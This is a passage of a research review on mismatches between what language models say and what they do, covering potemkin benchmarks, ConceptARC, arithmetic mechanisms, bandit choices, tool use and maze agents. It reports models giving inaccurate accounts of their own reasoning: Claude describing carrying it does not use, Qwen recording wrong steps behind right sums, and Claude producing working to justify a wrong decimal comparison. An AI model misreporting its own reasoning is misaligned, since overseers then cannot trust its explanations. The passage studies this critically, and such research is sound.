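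To make this precise, they let *X* be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that gives 1 to each string it counts as valid and 0 to the others, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set *S* of strings such that, for every interpretation *f* that a human might have,

if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

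A person who answers the whole keystone correctly must have understood the concept. An exam designed for people is therefore a valid test of a model if the model's possible misunderstandings are the same as theirs. A language model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with *f*\* on the whole keystone but differs elsewhere. Each string on which it differs is called a potemkin, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built.

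This definition treats a model's answers as a fixed function, so a single slip is enough to make that function differ from *f*\*. If the same standard applied to people, anyone who defined a haiku correctly and then miscounted the syllables in a line would show that the haiku definition was not a keystone.

### What the benchmark found

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models, released in 2024 or early 2025, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory, and 11 psychological biases. They graded the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2 percent correct.

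They then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had correctly defined. In the classification task, a model had to say whether an example fitted the concept. In the generation task, it had to write an example under extra constraints, such as using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In the editing task, it had to change an example to make it fit the concept or stop fitting it.

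The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate to correct for guessing, so a rate of 0.55 means the models misclassified about 27.5 percent of the examples. The other two are ordinary error rates. The models therefore made the fewest errors on classification, although guessing also helped them most there. A blog post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the results, but its corrected table also halves the generation and editing rates, which were never doubled.

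Error rates also differ widely between subjects, which the overall rates don't show. The table gives the seven models' average error rate in each subject, without the doubling.

| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models classified game-theory examples best and psychological biases worst, but the order reversed when they had to write examples. If the cause were a failure to understand certain concepts, the models would likely struggle with the same subjects on both tasks. The demands of each task probably matter more. One game-theory prompt asks for a three-by-three payoff table with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, which are outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. The prompt can also require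 every number in the table to be different. Many people who understand Pareto optimality would need several attempts to write such a table.

Each model wrote only one example per concept, so its error rate for generating game theory examples is based on at most nine answers. Game theory supplied 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall editing rate of 0.40 mostly reflects results in game theory.

### Models that disagree with themselves

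In the second procedure, the model grades its own answers, so no human labels are needed. Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models, the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, write five examples and five non-examples of each concept and then judge them in separate queries. The incoherence score is the share of judgments that contradict what the model was asked to write, again doubled.

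The average score was 0.22, which means the models contradicted themselves about 11 percent of the time. GPT-4o did so 32 percent of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30 percent. On game theory alone, Claude's rate was 52 percent, slightly worse than chance. The rates were only about 2 percent for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar test but asks for an example that isn't a standard textbook one. This change is useful because a model can otherwise repeat a famous haiku and then recognize it without applying the definition either time.

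Mancoridis and colleagues extended the self-grading to questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on many subjects. When a model answered a question correctly, they asked it to write and answer five related questions, and then to grade its answers in separate queries. In one case, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they would be third cousins, but it marked this answer wrong when grading it.

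On this test the doubled rate was 0.62, so about 31 percent of the grades were not the expected ones. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins, because the procedure misses any wrong answer that the model also grades as right. But the procedure can also overcount. It has the model put a subtle error into some answers, which the model should later mark as incorrect, so that a model can't score well by approving everything. If the model fails to introduce an error and later marks the answer as correct, the grade is accurate but counts as a potemkin. An ambiguous question or an arithmetic mistake can also produce a disagreement without any misunderstanding of the concept.

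According to the blog post, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted their own examples but did no better than other models on the MMLU test. The raw rate for o3-mini was about 2 percent on its own examples and 33 percent on the MMLU test, possibly because a model can make mistakes at many more points in an exam question with a worked answer than in a short example of a familiar concept.

DeepSeek-R1's results are similarly ambiguous. It failed on 39 percent of the constrained generation tasks but rejected few of the examples it wrote freely. It may have had a stable but wrong idea of the concepts, or it may have understood them well and had trouble only with the added constraints.

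### Slips, rival rules and leanings towards one answer

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect incoherence as well as misunderstanding. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the self-contradictions make it unlikely that a single rival rule for each concept explains all the failures, but they don't show whether the models had several competing notions of a concept or one correct notion that they applied unreliably.

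The classification errors are also hard to interpret because the published rates combine genuine and false examples. If there are equal numbers of each, a model whose category is too broad might accept every genuine example and 55 percent of the false ones. Its overall error rate would be 27.5 percent, the same as that of a model that misclassifies 27.5 percent of each kind at random.

Some newer models lean strongly towards one answer. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took definitions from an international standard, damaged half of them by removing a phrase or replacing some words, and asked five models whether the definitions were correct. For example, a hyperparameter is a variable that defines "the structure of a neural network and how it is trained", and the damaged version leaves out the neural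 network.

Most of the models caught the damaged definitions but also rejected many of the correct ones, sometimes for invented reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to do the opposite, often noticing a flaw in a definition and accepting it anyway. This is a kind of mismatch between what a model writes and how it answers, though Opus 4.6 may have considered the flaws too small to matter. Similarly, a model that rejects a clumsily worded official definition may still understand the term. The experiment tested how models judge definitions, so it doesn't show how they would do on the potemkin benchmark, but it does show why genuine and false examples need separate scores.

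Mancoridis and colleagues also simulated a stricter keystone, in which a model had to define a concept and classify several examples correctly, and then checked whether it classified ten more correctly. The stricter keystone predicted this only modestly better than a correct definition alone. If the models had fully understood some concepts and badly misunderstood others, a few correct classifications should have reliably distinguished the two. The small improvement suggests that the errors were scattered across many concepts, as slips would be. A model that errs independently on 27.5 percent of examples has only a 4 percent chance of getting ten in a row right, regardless of its earlier answers.

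### Whether a definition is a fair test

The framework assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it. This is an empirical claim, but Mancoridis and colleagues didn't test it by giving the tasks to people. They present errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make. The rhyme for "out" is convincing, but they chose these examples to illustrate the point, so the examples are little evidence of how people would do on the benchmark as a whole.

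The blog post objects that students often memorize definitions they can't apply, but still guesses that people would make fewer errors than the models did. That seems likely for the literary techniques and much less certain for the payoff tables. Luria's patient, who stated the tapping rule and broke it, is an extreme case, but she shows that a person can state a rule correctly and still misapply it. The three-year-olds show that healthy children can do this too. The benchmark can show that models often misapply concepts they have defined, but without a human comparison it can't show whether people would do the same.

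The labels vary in quality. For game theory, doctoral students in economics wrote the examples to be classified, and programs checked the models' own examples and edits. These labels are probably the most reliable. For literary techniques, Mancoridis and colleagues wrote some of the examples, took others from recent poetry competitions, and graded the models' writing themselves.

The labels for psychological biases are the most doubtful, because it can be hard to tell from one person's account of a quarrel whether they are catastrophizing or have a real problem. Mancoridis and colleagues collected 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Psychologists hired online read a definition of each bias and decided whether the writer of a post showed it. The majority opinion of three psychologists determined each label.

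Answers to the editing task were also hard to judge. In one question, a model had to add a line to a complaint about a boyfriend's rant so that the writer clearly did not show naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people have selfish motives. The model suggested "Maybe he's just having a bad day, and it's not that deep." One psychologist might accept this as charitable, while another might reject it because the rest of the post is still full of suspicion.

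Bad labels can't explain the whole result, though. If we leave out the psychological biases, the models still misclassified about a quarter of the examples after defining the concepts correctly.

### Correct rules and wrong grids

In the potemkin benchmark, a model defines a concept in one query and applies it in another, whereas Beger and colleagues asked for both in the same answer. Their grid puzzles come from ConceptARC, a collection of 480 tasks that each involve a simple idea such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". One team member compared each model's rule with the one the designers had intended, and a second reviewed the judgement. When four people independently classified a sample of 192 rules, each pair agreed on about 85 percent of them on average.

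When given the puzzles as images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. The table gives the results for models that could run Python code.

| | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated the intended rule | 40.0% | 14.4% | 23.5% |
| Produced the correct grid | 29.2% | 6.9% | 5.8% |
| Intended rules that came with a wrong grid (minimum) | 27% | 52% | 75% |
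| Grids that matched the stated rule | 97.4% | 96.6% | 93.6% |
| Answers with a visual error | 49.1% | 59.7% | 77.3% |
| Correct grid when the puzzle came as text | 75.6% | 55.0% | 60.4% |

The third row follows from the first two. Gemini produced the correct grid on only 5.8 percent of the tasks. Even if it stated the intended rule on all of these, it must have stated the rule but drawn a wrong grid on at least another 17.7 percent. On a naive reading, this gives Gemini a potemkin rate of at least 75 percent of the tasks on which it stated the intended rule.

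Yet over 90 percent of the grids matched the stated rule. An incorrect grid can still match the rule, because a correct grid must have the right size and the right colour in every cell, while a matching grid only has to show the transformation that the rule describes. If a model says it will remove the top and bottom objects and does so, but gets the width of the grid wrong by one column, its grid matches the rule but is incorrect.

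Beger and colleagues found many errors of this kind. The models often got the dimensions of a grid wrong, put an object slightly out of place, or confused the numbers that stand for colours. The model with the most visual errors also had the largest gap between its accuracy on rules and its accuracy on grids. o3's accuracy on images rose from 5.6 to 29.2 percent when it could run Python, probably because it could then use image-processing software to read the grid.

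All three models were far more accurate when they received the same grids as rows of numbers instead of as images. This is further evidence that they had trouble reading the images rather than following their rules. If they had been unable to apply the rules they stated, removing the images should not have helped so much.

The match between rules and grids is open to some doubt. The team had to decide whether a misplaced object was a visual error or the result of a slightly different rule, and they did this often, since about half or more of the answers to image puzzles contained visual errors. They also left out tasks with missing or badly formatted grids and those with unclear rules. But the match was about as good with text, at 98.1 percent for o3, 92.4 percent for Claude and 94.5 percent for Gemini, and the team could not attribute mismatches there to misread images.

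When a model used a rule that the designers had not intended, it often stated that rule. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This fitted all the examples but gave the wrong grid in the test. Its explanation shows that it had misidentified the task and then followed its own rule. Gemini can surely define "top" and "bottom", so an experimenter who had asked for those definitions and then looked only at the grid might have concluded that it defined a category correctly and applied something else.

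Newer puzzles can be used to estimate roughly how many errors are slips. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 tasks of this type, each with ten test grids instead of a few. They presented the grids as text. Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate of the openly available models they tested, got 63.5 percent of the test grids right. But even the best model got all ten right on fewer than 24 percent of the tasks.

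If every error were an independent slip, equally likely on every task, a model with 63.5 percent accuracy would get all ten grids right on about 1 percent of tasks. If it never slipped, and had either the right rule or a completely wrong one for each task, it would get all ten right on 63.5 percent of tasks. The actual figure lies between these. For example, a model that has the right rule on 70 percent of tasks, and slips on 10 percent of the grids in those tasks, would get 63 percent of all grids right and solve about 24 percent of tasks completely. Other combinations would also fit, since some tasks are harder than others and a wrong rule can sometimes give a right answer, but wrong rules and slips are probably both common.

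### GPT-4 and the "wudsy" objects

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) also found a close match between stated and applied rules in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*. They adapted an experiment in which people learn the meaning of an invented adjective such as "wudsy". For each small set of objects, which vary in size, colour and shape, the learner labels every object and then sees the correct labels. The hidden rule might be "blue or small", or it might depend on the rest of the set, as in "the same colour as another object".

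GPT-4 received written descriptions of the objects. For each new set, it had to state the rule it had inferred and then label the objects. Loo and colleagues translated its stated rules into code and compared the code's labels with GPT-4's. The two sets of labels matched on 96.3 percent of objects for the 34 rules that depended only on an object's own features, and on 95.5 percent for a sample of the 78 rules that involved comparisons or other relations within the set.

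GPT-4 often stated the wrong rule, such as "large and blue" when the true rule was "circle and blue". After the last set, its rule was equivalent to the true one for only 44.1 percent of the simpler rules and for none of the others.

These wrong rules make the high agreement more informative. If all of GPT-4's stated rules and labels had been correct, they would have agreed even if it had arrived at them independently. But on the harder rules, only 68.7 percent of its labels were correct towards the end of each run, so its stated rules predicted its labels much better than the true rules did. It made the mistakes that someone following its stated rule would make, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a potemkin.

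Loo and colleagues reasonably infer that the statements and the labels probably come from a common representation. But GPT-4 wrote the rule immediately before the labels, so it could have used its own text as an instruction. ConceptARC has a similar limitation, because a model gives its rule and its grid in the same answer, after reasoning about both. Close agreement in these experiments shows that models can follow a rule they have just written, but not that they would classify by that rule if nobody had asked them to state it.

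This may also explain much of the conflict with the potemkin results. When Beger and colleagues ran the text versions of 48 puzzles three times, a model's rules fell into the same class (intended, unintended or incorrect) all three times in only 54 to 56 percent of the cases they could compare. A model can use a different rule in each run and still follow that rule throughout the run. If an experimenter takes the stated rule from one run and the answers from another, the two will often be inconsistent, even if the model uses the same representation for both within each run. Familiar definitions are surely more stable than guesses about a puzzle, but a model may still interpret "paradox" or "naive cynicism" differently in separate queries.

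GPT-4 was more accurate on the "wudsy" task when it didn't have to state its rule. Late in each run, it labelled 98.7 percent of objects correctly for the simpler rules when it only had to give labels, and 93.4 percent when it had to state the rule first. For the harder rules, the figures were 73.7 and 68.7 percent. If GPT-4 was already classifying by the rules it stated, having to state them should have made little difference. It may sometimes classify by something more accurate than any rule it puts into words, and writing down a cruder rule may then change its labels to match. The drops are small, though, and Loo and colleagues ran each list only once per condition, so some of the difference could come from chance or from the longer prompt.

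## Models that describe a procedure correctly and carry out another

When a model misclassifies an example of a concept it has defined, the wrong answer reveals the mismatch. A mismatch between the procedure a model describes and the one it carries out can be harder to spot, because both can give the same answer.

### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got this, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, and then adding the tens.

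Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the calculation inside the model and found that the model instead runs two calculations side by side. One estimates the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60, and gets roughly 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The model then combines the two results to get 95. Any estimate from 91 to 99 would give the same answer without carrying, because 95 is the closest number ending in 5.

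The model's description is partly right, since it does use the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit. But Lindsey and colleagues found no sign that it carries the 1. They traced the sum both on its own and in the conversation where the model explained itself, and found the same two calculations each time.

Researchers have suggested that a model can describe one method of addition and use another because it learns the two skills differently. It learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text. It learns to add through whatever changes to its weights make its answers more accurate, and these changes don't have to produce the method that people describe.

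Lindsey and colleagues' tracing method replaces part of the model with a more readable approximation, built from 30 million units that often stand for recognizable concepts. They say this gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they publish are the successes. However, they checked part of the addition mechanism in the original model. The unit for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" also helps the model predict the year in a journal citation, and when they swapped it for the unit for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the unit to work out last digits, but it doesn't rule out a weaker carrying mechanism that the method missed.

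The model's answer was right, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the mismatch. Even the diagnostic items described earlier wouldn't help if both procedures gave the right answer to every sum. The model's errors might be more useful. Someone who forgets to carry gets an answer that is ten too low, and only when there is something to carry. A model that misjudges the size of the answer could be off by ten in either direction, even when there is nothing to carry.

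Earlier evidence indicated that language models don't add and subtract by the school method. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, including Meta's Llama3-8B, and found that the models rely on many small rules of thumb. When Llama3-8B calculates 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to other patterns in the numbers, and together the neurons make 158 the most likely answer.

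Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, or roughly 1.5 percent, were enough to reproduce most of Llama3-8B's arithmetic performance. They matched 91 percent of these neurons to a simple pattern, though they counted an overlap only a little above 60 percent as a match. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", as opposed to a general algorithm or a store of memorized answers. They studied how the models calculate, not how the models explain their calculations. But if these models describe carrying when asked, as Claude did, their descriptions are probably wrong too.

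*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) treats models' use of several mechanisms in parallel as a divergence from human cognition. For addition, the contrast may be smaller, since people also estimate sums and remember that 6 and 9 make 15. The difference is that people who have just carried a one can usually report that they did.

### Right sums from wrong steps

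An experimenter can also look for a mismatch by making the model write down each step. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave models a procedure for adding two numbers from right to left. At each step, the model adds the last digit of each number and any carry, puts the resulting digit at the front of the answer, and removes the digits it has used. It has to record the remaining digits, the carry and the answer so far at each step, and then give the final sum.

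Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, with its thinking mode turned off, got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right. It recorded the correct steps for only 24 of those 90. The table shows its attempt at 55900 + 40560.

| Step | Digits remaining | Correct carry and answer so far | What Qwen3-32B wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5590 and 4056 | 0, "0" | 0, "0" |
| 2 | 559 and 405 | 0, "60" | 0, "00" |
| 3 | 55 and 40 | 1, "460" | 0, "000" |
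| 4 | 5 and 4 | 0, "6460" | 0, "0000" |
| 5 | None | 0, "96460" | 0, "00000" |
| 6 | Not needed | – | 1, "00000" |

The last line that Qwen3-32B wrote implies a sum of 100000, but the model answered correctly with 96460. A five-digit sum is very unlikely to be right by luck, so the model must have worked it out in some way that its steps don't show. This mismatch was typical, as only 28 of its 594 correct answers, over sums of all lengths, agreed with its own final step.

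In these records, Qwen3-32B removed the used digits correctly more than 99.9 percent of the time, but its carry was right only 49.4 percent of the time, about what it would have scored by always writing the same digit. The new digit in the answer was right only 14.2 percent of the time. These errors are too frequent to be occasional slips. Asking the model to use the procedure still seems to have helped with long numbers. On 35-digit sums it got 39 percent right, compared with 26 percent when it gave only the answer and 14 percent when it reasoned step by step in its own way. Copying out the shrinking numbers may have helped it keep its place, even though it did the actual addition outside these written steps.

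A correct answer with wrong working is weaker evidence that a model used a different procedure if the answer is easy to guess. Barman and colleagues also gave models geometrical criteria, such as a test for whether three points lie on a line, and asked yes-or-no questions about specific points. OLMo-2-32B, an openly available model, answered 57.4 percent of the questions correctly but gave a sound derivation for only 17.6 percent. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the questions, so the model could have guessed most of the answers it got right without a sound derivation, and need not have had a second, better procedure.

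### Comparing 9.9 and 9.11

Some models describe a procedure correctly but get a simple case wrong. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o which is larger, 9.9 or 9.11. Both chose 9.11. When Zhang asked how to compare decimals, both gave the standard method: line up the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right. Claude used these two numbers as its worked example and concluded correctly that 9.90 is larger.

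An obvious alternative rule is to compare the digits after the point as whole numbers, so that 9.11 counts as larger than 9.9. Software version numbers work this way, and GPT-4o mentioned them when defending its answer. Both rules give the right answer for 9.8 and 9.3, so only pairs like 9.9 and 9.11, in which the smaller number has more digits, can show which rule a model is using.

Claude's explanation doesn't fit the rival rule very well. It said that 9.11 was larger because "90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place", which is a reason for the opposite conclusion. It also calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21, which is what someone gets by borrowing from the units column and forgetting to take the borrowed one away. Claude may have chosen 9.11 first and then produced working to support it, in which case its explanation doesn't include the rule behind its choice.

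Zhang attributes such failures to geometrically separate pathways for explaining and executing, a claim that needs evidence from inside the models. The conversations alone show that a model can explain a comparison correctly in one answer and get it wrong in another, whereas the mismatch in the 36 + 59 example can't be seen from the answers.

### Slips in long procedures

A model that follows the right procedure can still fail if the procedure is long. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, its chance of getting all *n* steps right is *p*ⁿ. At 99 percent accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps without an error about 37 percent of the time.

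In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the chance of making a mistake grows quickly with the number of disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The table gives the chance of a perfect solution for a player who knows the method but sometimes makes a mistake.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
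|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models could solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a few disks but failed completely with more. They failed at about the same point when the prompt included the algorithm. This suggests that finding the method wasn't the main difficulty, but it doesn't show that the models were following a different one. The ten-disk puzzle takes at least 1,023 moves, so a player who gets 99 percent of moves right will almost never solve it, even with written instructions.

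In a reply that lists the model Claude Opus as an author, Opus and Lawsen (2025) objected that a full list of moves can exceed the amount of text a model can produce. According to Zhang, they also reported better results when models wrote a program to solve the puzzle instead of listing the moves. A short program can be correct only if it captures the method, so this is good evidence that the models knew the method. It doesn't show how well they would carry out the steps themselves, which GPT-4 failed to do on the MiniSCAN puzzles.

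Barman and colleagues tested a much simpler procedure. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. In one version of the prompt, they also told it to start by assuming the answer is yes, read from left to right, and switch to no on reaching a counterexample. Including this rule improved the model's accuracy on short and moderately long sequences, but its accuracy still collapsed on long ones.

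Barman and colleagues conclude that being able to describe a rule is different from being able to apply it reliably. That is true, but a longer sequence also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. The rate at which accuracy falls can help distinguish these explanations. A constant error rate per number that gives 90 percent accuracy on 10 numbers should give 81 percent on 20 and 35 percent on 100. If accuracy instead stays high up to some length and then drops sharply, a constant error rate does not explain the drop.

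Barman and colleagues trained language models to add. Lucie-7B, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, got 98.6 percent of sums within that range right, but only 13.6 percent when the numbers were one or two digits longer. If it had kept making errors at the same rate per digit, its accuracy would have fallen by only a few percentage points. The model therefore hadn't learned a procedure that worked equally well at any length.

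Even so, the drop may have little to do with how the model adds two digits. When Barman and colleagues gave another model, Qwen3-0.6B, an extra signal marking each digit's place, its accuracy just beyond the training range rose from 0 to 72.9 percent. The signal contains no information about carrying, so some of the trouble with longer numbers must come from lining up the digits. A model that pairs the wrong digits will fail even if it knows how to add them.

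In a further test, each model read a word problem, wrote a general formula for it, and then applied that formula to a problem with a different story and different numbers. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems. It got 181 of these 191 right with the original numbers, but only 90 when the largest number had 13 digits.

Qwen3-32B most likely made errors on the large numbers because it couldn't do the arithmetic reliably, not because it abandoned its own rule. It got 43.5 percent right with its formula and 45.3 percent right when it received the same list of quantities and solved the problem directly, without first writing a formula.

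### Calculating one choice and making another

Some models finish a calculation correctly and then ignore the result, which long arithmetic can't explain. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found this in a standard decision problem called a multi-armed bandit. The player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible from several buttons, each of which gives random rewards around its own unknown average. A player who always presses the button that has done best so far may never discover a better one.

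A well-known solution is the upper confidence bound rule, or UCB. It gives each button a score made up of its average reward so far and a bonus for uncertainty, and the player presses the button with the highest score. In worked examples that Schmied and colleagues wrote to train models, the score of a button pressed *n* times is

score = average reward + √(1/*n*).

Other versions of the bonus include a logarithm, but the bonus always shrinks as a button gets more presses. A button that nobody has pressed has an infinite score, so the player has to try every button before relying on the averages.

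In one example, the player has pressed three of five buttons once each and received −1.91 from blue, 1.41 from green and 0.45 from red. The scores for these buttons are −0.91, 2.41 and 1.45. A greedy player would press green again, but UCB requires the player to press yellow or orange, which are still untried.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. They ran 64 games of 50 presses each. They counted a calculation as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, even when the numbers were slightly off. By this standard, 87 percent of the calculations were correct. But after a correct calculation, the model made the greedy choice 58 percent of the time and the choice that UCB required only 21 percent.

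Elsewhere in the paper, the share of correct calculations is 89 percent and the share of greedy choices is 64 percent. The figures of 58 and 21 percent may be shares of all presses instead of only those with a correct calculation. In that case, the model followed its correct calculations about 24 percent of the time, which leads to the same conclusion.

Schmied and colleagues define the greedy choice as the button with the highest score among those the model has already tried. Once the model has tried every button, UCB recommends the same one, and they count that choice as correct. So in every choice they count as greedy, the model passed over a button it had never pressed. Gemma2 therefore had trouble with the part of UCB that requires giving up a known reward to try something new, which is a narrower failure than a general inability to act on a calculation.

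Their other results fit this interpretation. When they made models try every button at the start, Gemma2 27B did nearly as well as UCB. The model's reluctance to explore was strong, but it also depended on how the problem was worded. In the ordinary game with ten options, without instructions to use UCB, the model tried about 65 percent of the options when they were coloured buttons and almost 90 percent when they were numbers.

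This is a much clearer case of a rival rule than the wrong grids in the ConceptARC puzzles, which mostly agreed with the rules the models stated in the same answer. Gemma2 also wrote its calculation and its choice in the same answer, but the greedy rule predicted its choices far better than the calculation did, so writing out a rule first doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the smaller Gemma2 2B and 9B on the models' own chains of thought using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns rewards. After training, both models earned rewards closer to those of the best possible play. The share of buttons the 2B model tried also rose by 12 percentage points in the game with ten buttons. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised that share further, from 50 to 70 percent.

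They say that this training narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but the improvements they describe are in exploration and reward, and the figures for the gap itself come from the larger 27B model. A model could learn to press new buttons because doing so is rewarded, without becoming more likely to act on a calculation it has written. Running the UCB test before and after training would show whether that had happened.

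### Knowing which tools a task needs

Newer models can search the web, query databases and use other tools, so they often have to decide whether a task needs one. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, compared models' judgments about which tools a task needs with the tools they used. In one condition, the model had to name the tools a task required without doing the task. In the other, it received the same task with the tools available and could use any or none of them.

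Li and colleagues measured the percentage of tasks on which a model named the right tools and subtracted the percentage on which it used the right tools. On tasks that always need tools, the difference was 42.58 percentage points for the standard version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the version that reasons before answering.

The results for tasks that need no tools suggest another explanation for this apparently large improvement in acting on what the model knows. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model judged correctly and the percentage on which it acted correctly. On tasks that need no tools, acting correctly means using none.

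| Model | Tools always needed: judged | Tools always needed: acted | No tools needed: judged | No tools needed: acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, standard | 97.1 | 54.5 | 8.0 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 96.5 | 94.5 | 24.6 | 18.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | 98.1 | 88.1 | 29.1 | 20.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 97.1 | 93.2 | 44.7 | 11.1 |

Both reasoning versions used tools more often, whether or not they needed them. A general increase in tool use would produce this pattern even if the models' actions followed their judgements no more closely than before. On tasks that need no tools, Claude scored 8.55 points higher on knowing than on acting without reasoning. With reasoning, this gap grew to 33.67 points, because its judgements got better while its behaviour got worse.

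The gaps were even larger on tasks that combine both kinds of work. OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly identified the tools it needed on 81.5 percent of these tasks but used exactly those tools on only 9.0 percent. The second measure is strict, since one unnecessary call counts as a failure.

An unnecessary call also may not contradict what the model said, because saying that a tool isn't necessary doesn't commit the model to not using it. A person who knows the capital of France may still look it up before printing it on a poster. Claude's reasoning version completed 96.2 percent of the tasks that needed no tools, so although its extra calls took time and money, they rarely stopped it from getting the right result. Cases where a model says it needs a tool and then doesn't use it are more convincing examples of failing to act on knowledge.

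### Beliefs, values and choices

An agent that makes a bad choice may have misunderstood its situation, may want the wrong thing, or may have failed to act on what it knows and wants. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small maze drawn in text. It could see the whole maze at every step. The study covers 3,194 decisions.

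Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs by training a separate program to read its position, and whether it had the key, from its activations. They estimated its values from its choices, by finding a set of values for the possible situations that made those choices most likely. The belief-action gap is then

expected value of the best move − expected value of the move the model chose,

where both expectations are averages over the positions the model might believe it is in. A gap of zero means that the model chose the best move by its own estimated beliefs and values, even if the move was objectively bad.

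When Okcu and colleagues forced the model to choose at once, the average gap was 0.467, compared with 0.268 after it had reasoned. The model's estimated beliefs became less precise. In situations the program hadn't seen during training, it identified the model's exact position 34.8 percent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 percent afterwards. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making its beliefs about the maze more precise.

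One weakness of the measure is that a vaguer belief can shrink the gap by itself. If the estimated belief is split evenly between a position where the model should go left and a mirror-image position where it should go right, the two moves have the same expected value, and neither can count as inconsistent with the belief. The estimated values are also rough. They predicted only 29.2 percent of the model's moves in new situations before reasoning and 45.2 percent afterwards, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among the four directions. Some of the fall in the gap may therefore come from the measurements rather than the model.

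The model's answers to direct questions are clearer evidence. Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at many points, asked it about the maze, and separately had it choose a move. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but any of its six answers about the current situation changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 161 cases it switched from a good move to a bad one, and in 66 of these all six answers stayed correct. In those 66 cases, the model had accurate information, at least when asked, and still switched to a worse move.

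Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose it anyway. These are the closest parallel to a patient who names the right pile and uses another, but three selected examples can't show how often this happens. The report and the move also came from separate queries, and only the query about the wall drew the model's attention to it.

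Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to gpt-oss-20b's written reasoning saying that the model's second choice was the correct move. This always changed the model's preferred move when the probability of the move it would eventually make was still below 70 percent, and changed it 62.5 percent of the time when that probability was already at least 95 percent. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6 percent of cases. So gpt-oss-20b usually acted on a direct statement about which move to make, whereas Gemma2 often disregarded scores that it had calculated itself. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one reason for the different results may be that a model still has to draw its own conclusion from a table of scores.

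## Models that apply rules they cannot state

Gemma2 calculated what a rule required and then did something else. The opposite case is following a rule reliably without being able to state it, and a double dissociation requires both cases. Psychologists have looked for the opposite case in people since the 1960s, and their arguments about how to test for it are useful for language models too.

### What people can report

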